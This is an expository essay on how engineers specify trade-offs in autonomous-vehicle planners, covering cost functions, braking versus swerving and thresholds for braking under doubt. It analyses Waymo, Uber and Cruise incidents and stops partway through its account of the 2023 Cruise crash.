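# Specifying moral decisions for autonomous vehicles when the programmer cannot foresee every situation

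## Why driving decisions are made before the drive begins

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle, so that no human has to watch the road. Taxis already run this way in several American cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Like any driver, such a vehicle keeps making choices that leave someone worse off, such as giving a cyclist less room or making the cars behind wait longer. The harm from a driving choice is the injury, death, fear, delay or lost help that it brings to anyone inside or outside the vehicle. How the vehicle weighs these harms against each other depends on work that engineers finished before it left the depot.

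### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually split the driving task into four steps. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity. It also marks out the area the vehicle can drive on. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next several seconds. The planner compares possible movements of the vehicle and picks one. Control turns that movement into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes, and the loop starts again with new sensor data. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this as the classical design. Waymo describes its own vehicles in much the same way, but adds a detailed map that the company makes of each area before it operates there.

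The planner picks a trajectory, meaning a path together with the speed at each point along it. Software often stores a trajectory as a list of positions at equal time steps, so the points are farther apart where the vehicle moves faster. In each cycle, the planner generates a number of trajectories, scores each one with a formula called a cost function, and chooses the one with the lowest score. A constraint is a limit that a trajectory may not cross, however well it scores otherwise. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) gives speed limits and other traffic rules as examples.

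The planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020) uses such a formula to score trajectories. A trajectory's score worsens if it collides with another road user, leaves too little distance to the car in front or crosses the stop line at a red light, and improves the further it gets along the route. When the prediction step gives several possible movements for another car, the planner calculates a score for each and weights it by that movement's probability. The planner excludes trajectories that require more acceleration or a tighter curve than the vehicle can manage.

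*Integrating Higher-Order Dynamics and Roadway-Compliance into Constrained ILQR-based Trajectory Planning* (2023) simulates a car passing a parked vehicle. The car travels at 10 metres per second in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the parked vehicle, 30 metres ahead, takes up 1.7 metres of that lane. The remaining 1.8 metres are too narrow for the car to pass with any margin, so it has to use part of the opposite lane, where another car is approaching at the same speed. The planner slowed the car for the oncoming one while already moving it sideways, and kept it at least 0.4 metres from both vehicles.

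The vehicle could have waited behind the van until the road was empty, which is easier on the oncoming driver but worse for its passengers and the traffic behind. It could also have gone through faster and closer. If engineers write the 0.4 metres as a constraint, the planner rejects a gap of 0.39 metres even when taking it would save a minute, but if they write clearance as a cost, the planner accepts the tighter gap when it saves enough time. The chance that the van's driver opens his door and steps out affects the plan only if someone included it in the predictions or the costs.

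### Written or trained months earlier

A human driver decides on the spot. Goodall (2014) centres his argument in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* on the contrast with an automated vehicle, which interprets its sensor data at the moment of the event but decides using logic that people "developed and coded months or years ago". The people who wrote the vehicle's cost function had much longer to decide, so they lack the excuse of a driver who swerves badly with half a second to react.

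The view of Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, that decisions made in advance matter only when injury is unavoidable looks too narrow. He wrote that if the vehicle can avoid a crash, it takes the safest path and there is no problem. But the way a vehicle passes a van leaves somebody worse off even when nobody is hurt, and the clearest recent example of a decision made in advance involved no crash.

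In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had features to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the update, a vehicle that had correctly stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on past the extended stop arm. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, which published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The first known event was on 22 September, and police had issued 12 citations by mid-November, though no vehicle hit anyone. The release had combined a sensible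 feature for yielding to buses with a new prediction method weeks before that first event, and the combination made vehicles pass school buses without any engineer having to write an instruction to do so.

Machine learning changes how the priorities get into the vehicle, but they are still set before the drive. In an end-to-end system, engineers train a network to go from sensor data to driving without hand-written steps in between. One motive is that rule-based planners adapt poorly to the variety of real roads, as *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes. Most research systems of this type still produce a trajectory, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), partly because people can check a trajectory for collisions or discomfort. In *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the network scores every trajectory on a preset list, and the vehicle follows the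 one with the highest score. (A reward function like this is a cost function with the sign reversed.) The scores can reflect closeness to human driving, safety or obedience to traffic rules, and people choose these criteria and the training examples in advance.

In *The folly of trolleys* (2018), Heather Roff, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, objected that the usual picture of a programmer settling a dilemma in advance is inaccurate. She explained that a vehicle probably runs on something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the system never knows the full state of the world. The system holds probabilities over what that state might be and picks the action with the best expected reward over a sequence of future steps. There is no single moment of choice with known outcomes, and the best action may even be "unknowable by a human engineer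 a priori". Roff's objection is right, but engineers are still responsible for deciding what makes one manoeuvre better than another, even though they do not pick the manoeuvre itself. Roff herself concludes that we should question the objectives they set.

The other qualification is that people sometimes intervene during the drive. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while it was loading children. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The worker made the mistake during the drive, but the decision to let one remote answer override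 a stop was made beforehand.

### The bridge

Goodall's main example began with the psychologist Gary Marcus, who in 2012 asked readers of the *New Yorker* to imagine their car doing fifty miles an hour on a bridge when a school bus with forty children crosses its path; FlowingData's *Machines and built-in morality* (2012) reprints the passage. Marcus offered two choices, to swerve and risk the owner's life or to keep going and risk the children's. Goodall made the case more like engineering. His vehicle is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane, and it has three options:

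- **A.** Veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving one vehicle.
- **B.** Hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash involving two vehicles.
- **C.** Try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, nobody crashes. If it does not, the two vehicles collide off-centre, and the crash is severe.

To compare them, the planner needs a number for each. Goodall offered what he called a primitive form of the formula:

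$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X} s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that could follow from one trajectory, *s(x)* is the severity of outcome *x*, and *P(x|X)* is the probability of that outcome if the vehicle takes the trajectory. The trajectory's expected harm is the sum, over all these outcomes, of severity times probability. The planner selects the trajectory with the lowest expected harm.

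This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. A severe injury counts as 10 and a moderate one as 4, the automated vehicle carries one passenger, the bus has a 90% chance of not correcting, and everyone in a crash suffers the same injury.

| Option | Count only the vehicle's passenger | Add the bus driver | Add one bus passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Off the bridge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
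| B. Head-on | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| C. Squeeze past | 9 | 18 | 27 |

The planner picks B in the first two columns and A in the last, even though the probabilities are the same in each. If a moderate injury is weighted 3 instead of 4, the planner picks B in the last column too.

Goodall divided his formula the same way, into a technical part and a moral part. Working out the possible trajectories, their outcomes and the probabilities is technically hard, since the software has to do it in a fraction of a second from imperfect data and also assess how reliable its estimates are. Setting *s* is morally hard, because death, injury and property damage have no common unit, and better sensors will not supply one. Leaving *s* out does not avoid the problem, because the vehicle then has no way to distinguish A from B.

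### Why listing cases never ends

An engineer might prefer to specify what the vehicle should do in each situation. Goodall tested this idea on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, replacing "robot" with "automated vehicle". The first law says that the vehicle may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Software applies this literally. Hard braking can give passengers whiplash, so the law forbids it, even to prevent a collision. The law may also keep the car in the driveway, because entering traffic carries some risk of hurting someone.

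The obvious exception, to brake hard when the collision would be worse than the whiplash, requires comparing severities and so reintroduces *s*. The rules would also need further repairs, because vehicles keep meeting new situations, such as freak accidents and new road designs. Upgrades to the vehicle create cases that the old rules did not have to cover, as the August 2025 release did for school buses. Each new rule also needs someone with the moral authority to settle it. Goodall asked what should happen on the bridge if the bus is empty, or has one passenger, or two, or three, and whether it matters if they are children.

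Waymo's freeway driving in 2026 fits this argument fairly well. In April and May its vehicles drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without collisions or injuries. California then barred the vehicles from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. Most of the school-bus violations that regulators are now examining also came after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The updates may well have lowered the rate of failures per mile, which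 cannot be determined from raw counts, but they did not prevent further failures.

The argument is stronger against lists of cases than against general principles. A cost function can rate a trajectory in a situation nobody imagined, but only by the terms it contains. Goodall still included broad rules, such as preferring injury to death. The vehicle would brake and evade when those rules gave no answer, and training on human judgements would come later.

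### Three kinds of failure

Some driving failures happen because the vehicle did not detect something, not because its priorities were wrong. In Phoenix in April 2026, the software failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp. No ranking of construction zones against other hazards would have helped, because the vehicle had not detected the zone. The Austin vehicle was in a similar position once it had accepted a false answer about the bus.

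Sometimes a vehicle cannot physically avoid a crash. Goodall describes one stopped at a traffic light with queued cars on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama, whom he cites, call this an inevitable collision state, in which a collision will occur whatever the vehicle does. Perfect sensors would not eliminate these situations, because people and animals do things that no model predicted.

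Sometimes the vehicle saw the situation and could have acted well, but its priorities were wrong or did not cover the situation. Only this kind of failure is a specification gap, the difference between what the written rules or costs tell the vehicle to do and what the people responsible for it would want in that situation. The school-bus case is one example. Another occurred on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records. Cases where the priorities did not cover the situation are harder to document. A likely example is a collision that Claims Journal links to one of the November recalls. It happened after a Waymo vehicle obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view.

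It is not always clear whether an incident came from wrong priorities or from a failure to recognise a hazard. Waymo's filing on the construction zones cites "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Priorities can also be set outside the planner. In May 2024 a Waymo vehicle pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists among the conditions for such a collision that the perception system had given the object a "low damage score". That score is a judgement about what is bad to hit, made in a system meant to report what is there.

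The hardest distinction to draw is between a crash that physics made unavoidable and one that an earlier choice made unavoidable. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from between stopped cars near her school, and a Waymo vehicle doing 17 mph struck her, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human driver, as modeled by Waymo, would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison puts the human in the same situation, so it doesn't test whether the vehicle approached too fast. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the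 vehicle showed appropriate caution at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. If 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour, the specification was already inadequate before the child stepped out, when slowing down would have delayed the vehicle by only a few seconds.

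## Braking and avoiding obstacles when a collision is imminent

The vehicle in Santa Monica braked hard once the child was in front of it, as most people would want any driver to do. Some researchers and engineers believe that a few such reactions can handle nearly every emergency, without anyone having to specify whose injury matters more.

### The case for a few simple rules

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, proposed in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that programmers weight general rules for emergencies: decelerate, avoid humans, avoid obstacles as they arise, stay in the lane. A more refined ethical ranking could fail in practice because a vehicle cannot immediately determine what another driver will do, how many people are in the next car or how badly a particular crash would hurt them.

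Smith also considered the total number of deaths. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and poor decisions such as speeding or driving drunk contribute to the vast majority of crashes. He was willing to accept that simple rules would sometimes give a bad result if they helped to bring in vehicles that do not make those mistakes. His precedent was automatic braking in ordinary cars, which saves lives even though it occasionally reacts to objects that do not exist or misses real ones.

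Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, as saying in 2016 that the answer to a trolley problem is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". He explained that the system's confidence is much higher for things directly in front of the car, and that it controls hard braking more precisely than a swerve. His team's cars had never had to choose between hitting a stroller and hitting a grandmother, and he thought that such a choice would usually mean that the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. Braking at that earlier point could often prevent the collision, because a car that immediately brakes at full force on dry asphalt can stop within the distance it would otherwise cover in two seconds, from any speed up to about 110 km/h.

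Goodall would have the vehicle brake and evade by default when his rules do not settle a situation, which is a broader default than Chatham's. Goodall noted that at highway speeds, combining braking with a swerve, or even swerving and accelerating, is often more effective. Chatham would allow that only in a "pretty extreme situation". People who favour simple rules disagree mainly about whether the vehicle should steer at all.

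### Davnall's argument against swerving

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019), Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, developed Chatham's answer into a full argument. She considers a well-maintained car that detects an imminent collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. The car will hit a different thing in each case, but not another vehicle on the road. She concludes that it should always brake in a straight line.

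Her argument begins with the tyres. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is not moving relative to it, so it grips through static friction. This friction has a maximum, and a tyre that exceeds it starts to slide and grips less. Because the tyres are the car's only means of changing its motion, Davnall treats the maximum as a budget that braking and steering share. Braking acts along the direction of travel and steering acts across it, so the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

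$$a_{\text{brake}}^2+a_{\text{steer}}^2\le a_{\text{max}}^2$$

A car that uses 60% of its grip for steering still has 80% for braking, but one that uses 90% has only 44%. Davnall adds the two forces, which overstates how much mild steering reduces braking. The overstatement matters less for the sharp swerves she has in mind.

Less braking means a faster impact, and impact speed strongly affects injury. Davnall cites Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, who found that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. Small reductions in speed matter most at these urban speeds, whereas a pedestrian hit at 60 mph is not much safer than one hit at 65 mph.

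Swerving also makes a skid more likely. A sliding car is harder for other people to avoid, and it may spin and strike something with its side, where the crumple zone gives no protection. Davnall cites a study by D. C. Richards in which a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph (48 km/h) is 3% in a frontal crash and 25% when the impact is on the driver's side. At 40 mph (64 km/h), the risks are 17% and 85%.

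Given these disadvantages, only a large difference between the things the car could hit would justify a swerve, and the car would have to detect that difference. Davnall doubts that it can. Sensors at car height cannot count the people behind the front row of a group, and clothing hides how frail someone is. Some thought experiments make the choice depend on whether a pedestrian is drunk or a criminal, which the car could learn only through constant surveillance of everyone near the road. Children who have run into the road may also jump back towards the pavement just as the car steers that way. If the car leaves the road, it needs to know the height of the kerb and whether the grass hides a ditch.

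Davnall's argument is convincing for the case she defines, in which every path leads to a collision and swerving mostly exchanges one victim for another at a higher speed. But she extends her conclusion to an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, where the only person nearby steps out in front of it. The car might miss that person by swerving, and there is nobody else to hit. She still prefers braking, because the car could not be sure of the grip or the ground beside the road. Here the argument depends on how well a car can judge and control a swerve, and engineers have learned more about that since 2019.

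Davnall is more cautious about cases involving other vehicles, where she claims only that a policy of emergency stops is "at least good enough to be worth considering". If a truck leaves its lane and comes straight at the car, braking does little to soften the collision. With enough distance and a low kerb, it may be safer to mount the pavement and then stop, but a narrow or crowded street may offer nowhere safe to go. Davnall thinks the car should brake in either case, because a slower car can turn more sharply and braking gives the truck driver more room to correct.

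### When there is a free gap

Suppose instead that an obstacle blocks the lane and there is empty road 2 metres to the side. Suppose also that the tyres can produce an acceleration *a* of 7.85 m/s², which is 80% of gravity and typical of dry asphalt. A car travelling at speed *v* then needs these distances to stop or to move sideways by *y*:

$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}\qquad d_{\text{swerve}}=v\sqrt{\frac{2y}{a}}$$

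The square root is the time that the sideways movement takes. For 2 metres it is 0.71 seconds at any speed.

| Speed | Stop | Move 2 m sideways | Move 2 m sideways and straighten up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 6 m | 8 m |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 10 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 49 m | 20 m | 28 m |

Doubling a car's speed quadruples its stopping distance but only doubles the distance it needs to swerve. Below about 40 km/h the car needs less room to stop than to swerve, and above that it needs more. Choosing wrongly also has worse consequences at higher speeds. If an obstacle is just far enough away for the car to swerve around it, a car that instead brakes in a straight line hits it at about 22 km/h from an initial speed of 50 km/h, and at about 77 km/h from 100 km/h.

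These formulas underestimate the distance a swerve needs. They treat the car as a point with no width and assume that it can steer at full force instantly, whereas real tyres need time to build up a sideways force. A car that has just moved 2 metres aside is also still travelling sideways at 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), and will soon leave the gap unless it steers back. The last column of the table assumes that the car must be pointing straight ahead again by the time it has moved 2 metres. This makes each swerve about 40% longer and raises the speed above which swerving needs less distance than braking to 57 km/h. At 50 km/h, the better manoeuvre therefore depends on how much free road there is beyond the obstacle.

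For the Santa Monica vehicle, which was doing 17 mph (27 km/h), the formulas give 3.7 metres to stop and 5.4 metres to move 2 metres sideways. It also had no good gap to steer into. According to NTSB, the girl came out of a queue in the opposite lane and the vehicle struck her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. Steering left would have aimed the vehicle at the queue, and steering right would have taken it in the direction she was moving. It carried no passengers whom hard braking could hurt. Waymo says its vehicle had slowed to less than 6 mph at impact. If so, it had lost at least seven eighths of its kinetic energy, and this is probably the clearest recent example of hard braking reducing harm.

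### Tests of emergency steering

In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated 1,880 emergencies at a T-junction, with different speeds, road grip and time left before the collision. Strategies that included steering avoided 81% of the collisions and lowered the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone.

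By the simple formulas, halving the road grip doubles the stopping distance but lengthens the distance needed to swerve by only about 40%. Lower grip therefore favours steering, though on a slippery road there may not be enough room for either manoeuvre.

In European cities the gain from steering looks much smaller. Kovaceva, Flannagan and colleagues (2025), in *Safety performance assessment of new AEB and AES for car-to-VRU collisions*, simulated urban crashes in which a pedestrian or cyclist crosses in front of a car. Automatic braking alone prevented most of the crashes, deaths and serious injuries, and adding automatic steering improved the result by less than 1%. Steering helped when the person became visible too late for the brakes and the car had room to move aside within its lane. These findings are consistent with the T-junction results, because the emergencies that Arab and colleagues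 simulated were probably harder to avoid by braking, which left more for steering to prevent.

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, tried this on a real vehicle. When their system predicts a collision with a pedestrian, it generates several braking trajectories and several steering ones, estimates the risk of each and follows the one with the lowest risk. They found that steering could avoid some collisions that braking could not. In line with current regulation, the car steers only within its own lane, which sounds like a severe limit but still leaves useful room. A car in a lane 3.5 metres wide has about 0.8 metres free on each side. By the formula above, it can move that far within about 6 metres at 50 km/h, which is half its stopping distance. (This work and the study by Kovaceva and colleagues came out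 of the same EU project and share two Bosch engineers, so they are not fully independent.)

Davnall calls a swerve "wildly uncontrolled", but recent experiments only partly support her. In *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025), a controller steered a real car, at the limit of its grip, around an obstacle, slowed it down and completed the lane change safely. In MPC (model predictive control), the controller repeatedly uses a mathematical model of the car to plan the next few seconds.

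*SPLIT* (2026) shows how a car can skid when that model is inaccurate. A car travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) had 20 metres to slow to 5 m/s and move into the next lane. With the standard controller, braking and steering together exceeded the available grip, and the car slid so badly that the team stopped the run. The researchers then corrected the model with data from ordinary driving, and in the second run the controller steered less sharply and kept the car under control. The first run produced the kind of skid that Davnall feared, but one run with each controller is too few to establish how often such a swerve fails.

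A fixed rule against swerving would fail to prevent some avoidable collisions, probably most of them at higher speeds or with people who appear late, while a fixed rule in favour of swerving would cause skids. The evidence fits a planner that compares braking with swerving and swerves only when there is good reason to trust both the gap and the estimate of tyre grip. Otherwise, braking remains the safer default.

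### What "avoid obstacles" leaves out

A planner that can brake and swerve well still needs to know what is worth avoiding, and at what price to other people. The philosopher Patrick Lin opened *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an article from 2013, with a small branch that pokes out onto a highway. If nothing is coming the other way, a human driver drifts a little over the centre line and passes it. An automated car might stop completely because the law forbids it to cross a double yellow line, and the drivers behind would then run into it. Stopping satisfies every rule on Smith's list: the car decelerates, hits no human and no obstacle, and stays in its lane. The people behind it are not on the list. (Whether the car may cross the line is a question about which rules take priority.)

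Davnall answers the worry about traffic behind by arguing that the law blames a driver who follows too closely, and that collisions from behind tend to be mild because both vehicles were going at about the same speed when the braking began. The legal point is sound. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that a driver received a citation for following too closely after hitting a Waymo vehicle from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian. But fault determines only who is liable, and a specification also has to deal with who gets hurt.

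The claim that such collisions are mild fails in one of Davnall's own examples, in which a tarpaulin blows in front of a car that a large truck is tailgating. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h, 20 metres apart. The car brakes at 7.85 m/s², and the truck driver reacts after one second and brakes at only 5 m/s². The truck hits the car about 2.6 seconds after the car starts braking, when the truck is going 45 km/h faster than the car. Driving through the tarpaulin with gentler braking would almost certainly be better.

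Davnall agrees about the outcome but objects that a car allowed to hit harmless objects will sometimes be wrong about what is harmless. The Phoenix utility pole with the low damage score suggests she is right to worry. Still, a rule to avoid all obstacles equally also implies a judgement, that a tarpaulin matters as much as a child. Lin made a similar point about animals. Hitting a cow is far more dangerous for the people in the car than hitting a raccoon, so a swerve that makes sense to avoid a cow may be reckless to avoid a raccoon.

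People in the space beside the car are easy to overlook too. In Los Angeles in July 2026, a car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. A woman was critically injured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The swerve came after the first impact, so it was probably not an attempt to save the pedestrian, but it led to a second collision with a vehicle that had been outside the car's path.

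In IEEE Spectrum's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, Goodall imagines a 2034 lawsuit over a pedestrian hit by an automated car that had no time to brake. The better choice would have been to swerve across the centre line into an empty driverless vehicle, and the family's lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car did not. A designer who had written only "avoid obstacles" would have no good answer, because under that rule the empty vehicle and the pedestrian count the same.

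An instruction to brake is also incomplete unless it specifies how hard. *Characterization of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Acceleration in Modern Light Vehicles* (Witmer, Kidd and Graci, 2026) compared how current cars brake for pedestrians. In daytime tests that ended in a collision, impact speeds were lower but the braking was more abrupt for occupants. At night with low beams, one pattern of braking was gentler on occupants but produced the highest impact speed. Abrupt braking can seriously harm occupants. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports 11 injuries in 2025 among people testing Waymo's vehicles, largely from aggressive braking. One unexplained stop in Phoenix kept a test driver off work for over 150 days.

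Someone also has to define when a collision is imminent. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake for cases that the main driving system handles too late. When the vehicle ahead braked suddenly in simulation, the backup missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It was much less reliable when road users crossed from the side, braking in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions (76%) and also in 799 of 71,497 harmless encounters (about 1%).

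The designers kept false alarms that low by making the system wait until several consecutive sensor scans agreed. A shorter wait would probably catch some of the 8,387 collisions the system missed but also cause more needless emergency stops. The acceptable number of needless stops per prevented collision depends on who might be hit, who is in the car and who is following it.

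## Slowing or stopping when the vehicle is in doubt

Emergency braking deals with collisions a second or two away. Far more often, an automated vehicle has time to react but cannot identify what it detects, has lost a sensor, or has reached a junction where the traffic lights are dark. It then needs a fallback, an alternative to continuing as planned. The fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. An Arizona executive order from 2018, quoted in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes this condition as "a reasonably safe state, such as bringing the vehicle to a complete stop".

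Stopping is an attractive default because a stationary car cannot run anyone over, and stopping gives the car or a remote operator time to assess the situation. It also requires very little working equipment, so a car that has lost most of its computing power can usually still brake in its lane.

A stopped car still takes up space, and the harm this does depends on where the car is and who is waiting. Stopping in a parking bay delays the passenger by a few minutes, but stopping across the exit of a fire station could delay a fire engine and lead to the death of somebody several streets away, whom the car's sensors will never detect. The definition of a minimal risk condition does not specify whose risk the stop should minimise.

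### How sure the vehicle should be before it brakes

Suppose the sensors pick up something that may or may not be a real obstacle in the lane. Let *p* be the probability that it is real and that the car will hit it unless it brakes. The planner should brake when the expected loss from driving on is greater than the expected loss from a needless stop:

$$p\,L_{\text{hit}}>(1-p)\,L_{\text{stop}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L_{\text{stop}}}{L_{\text{hit}}+L_{\text{stop}}}$$

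If the object might be a person, hitting it could be 10,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing. The car should then brake whenever *p* is above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. If the object could only be a cardboard box, the ratio might be 2 to 1, and the car should brake only above 33%.

The loss from a needless stop also matters. In this table, it is 1 on a quiet street and 100 on a fast road with a truck close behind. All the losses are invented.

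| What might be in the lane | Loss from hitting it | Brake on the quiet street above | Brake on the fast road above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| A box | 2 | 33% | 98% |

No single threshold fits all four cases. With a 1% threshold everywhere, a car on the quiet street would ignore a 0.5% chance of a person, accepting an expected loss of 50 to avoid one of about 1. The same car would brake for a 10% chance of a box, accepting an expected loss of 0.9 to avoid one of only 0.2. Goodall made a similar point in IEEE Spectrum about crossing a double yellow line. A car might be 98% or 99.99% confident that the other lane is clear, and engineers have to decide in advance how much confidence is enough. That may depend on whether the car is avoiding a plastic bag or a fallen pedestrian.

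A car's perception system often detects an object without being able to tell for certain what it is. Suppose it gives a 99.9% chance of a harmless plastic bag and a 0.1% chance of a person, and that the expected loss is 10 for driving on and about 1 for braking. The car should brake, but if its planner receives only the most likely label, "bag", it will drive on. The planner therefore also needs the probabilities of the less likely labels, at least when one of them is a person.

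The formula also assumes that braking prevents the collision. If braking can only reduce the impact speed, *L*<sub>hit</sub> should be the part of the loss that the lower speed avoids. That part is still large for a pedestrian, so the car should brake hard even when it is too late to stop.

A threshold of 0.01% is useful only if the system's probabilities are accurate at that level. Goodall notes that a typical American driver crashes about once in 257,000 kilometres, so it will take a long time to collect reliable crash probabilities for each type of situation. Slowing down gently partly avoids this problem. It has much smaller downsides than an emergency stop, so it makes sense at much lower probabilities, and it gives the system more time to identify the object.

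### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled her | What it predicted or did |
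|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Predicted that she was stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted the same |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
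| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Planned a gentle slowdown and sounded an alert |

Uber's car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. She had been walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators had reported people crossing this way, and its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

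Uber defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in during that second, but the software did not alert her when the second began. After the second, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

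The speeds in the NTSB's report allow a rough estimate of how much difference this made. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Removing only the one-second delay would still have left the impact speed at around 35 mph, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up.

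Volvo had built the car with its own automatic brake. Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked, assuming ideal sensors. With the brake on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Perception clearly failed in Tempe, since the software never identified the woman the car hit as a pedestrian. But a better specification could have compensated for that at several points. When the car was 3.9 seconds and 74 metres away, the software had already changed its label for her twice. Braking at 2.7 m/s², about a third of an emergency stop, would have stopped the car before it reached her. A rule to slow down for any object near the lane that the software could not identify consistently would have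 been enough, even without a correct label. The decisions to suppress braking and not to soften an unavoidable impact were entirely matters of specification. Most of the car's remaining speed at impact was therefore due to the specification, although perception and prediction account for the late recognition.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by a video streaming on her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a system under development. That seems fair if another safeguard is working, but here the other safeguard was the operator, who heard no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber later kept each object's history when its label changed, phased out the suppression and let the car brake to make a crash less severe.

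### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise, then 80% owned by General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the causes and filed a redacted version of Exponent's analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

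The woman landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, which was about the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

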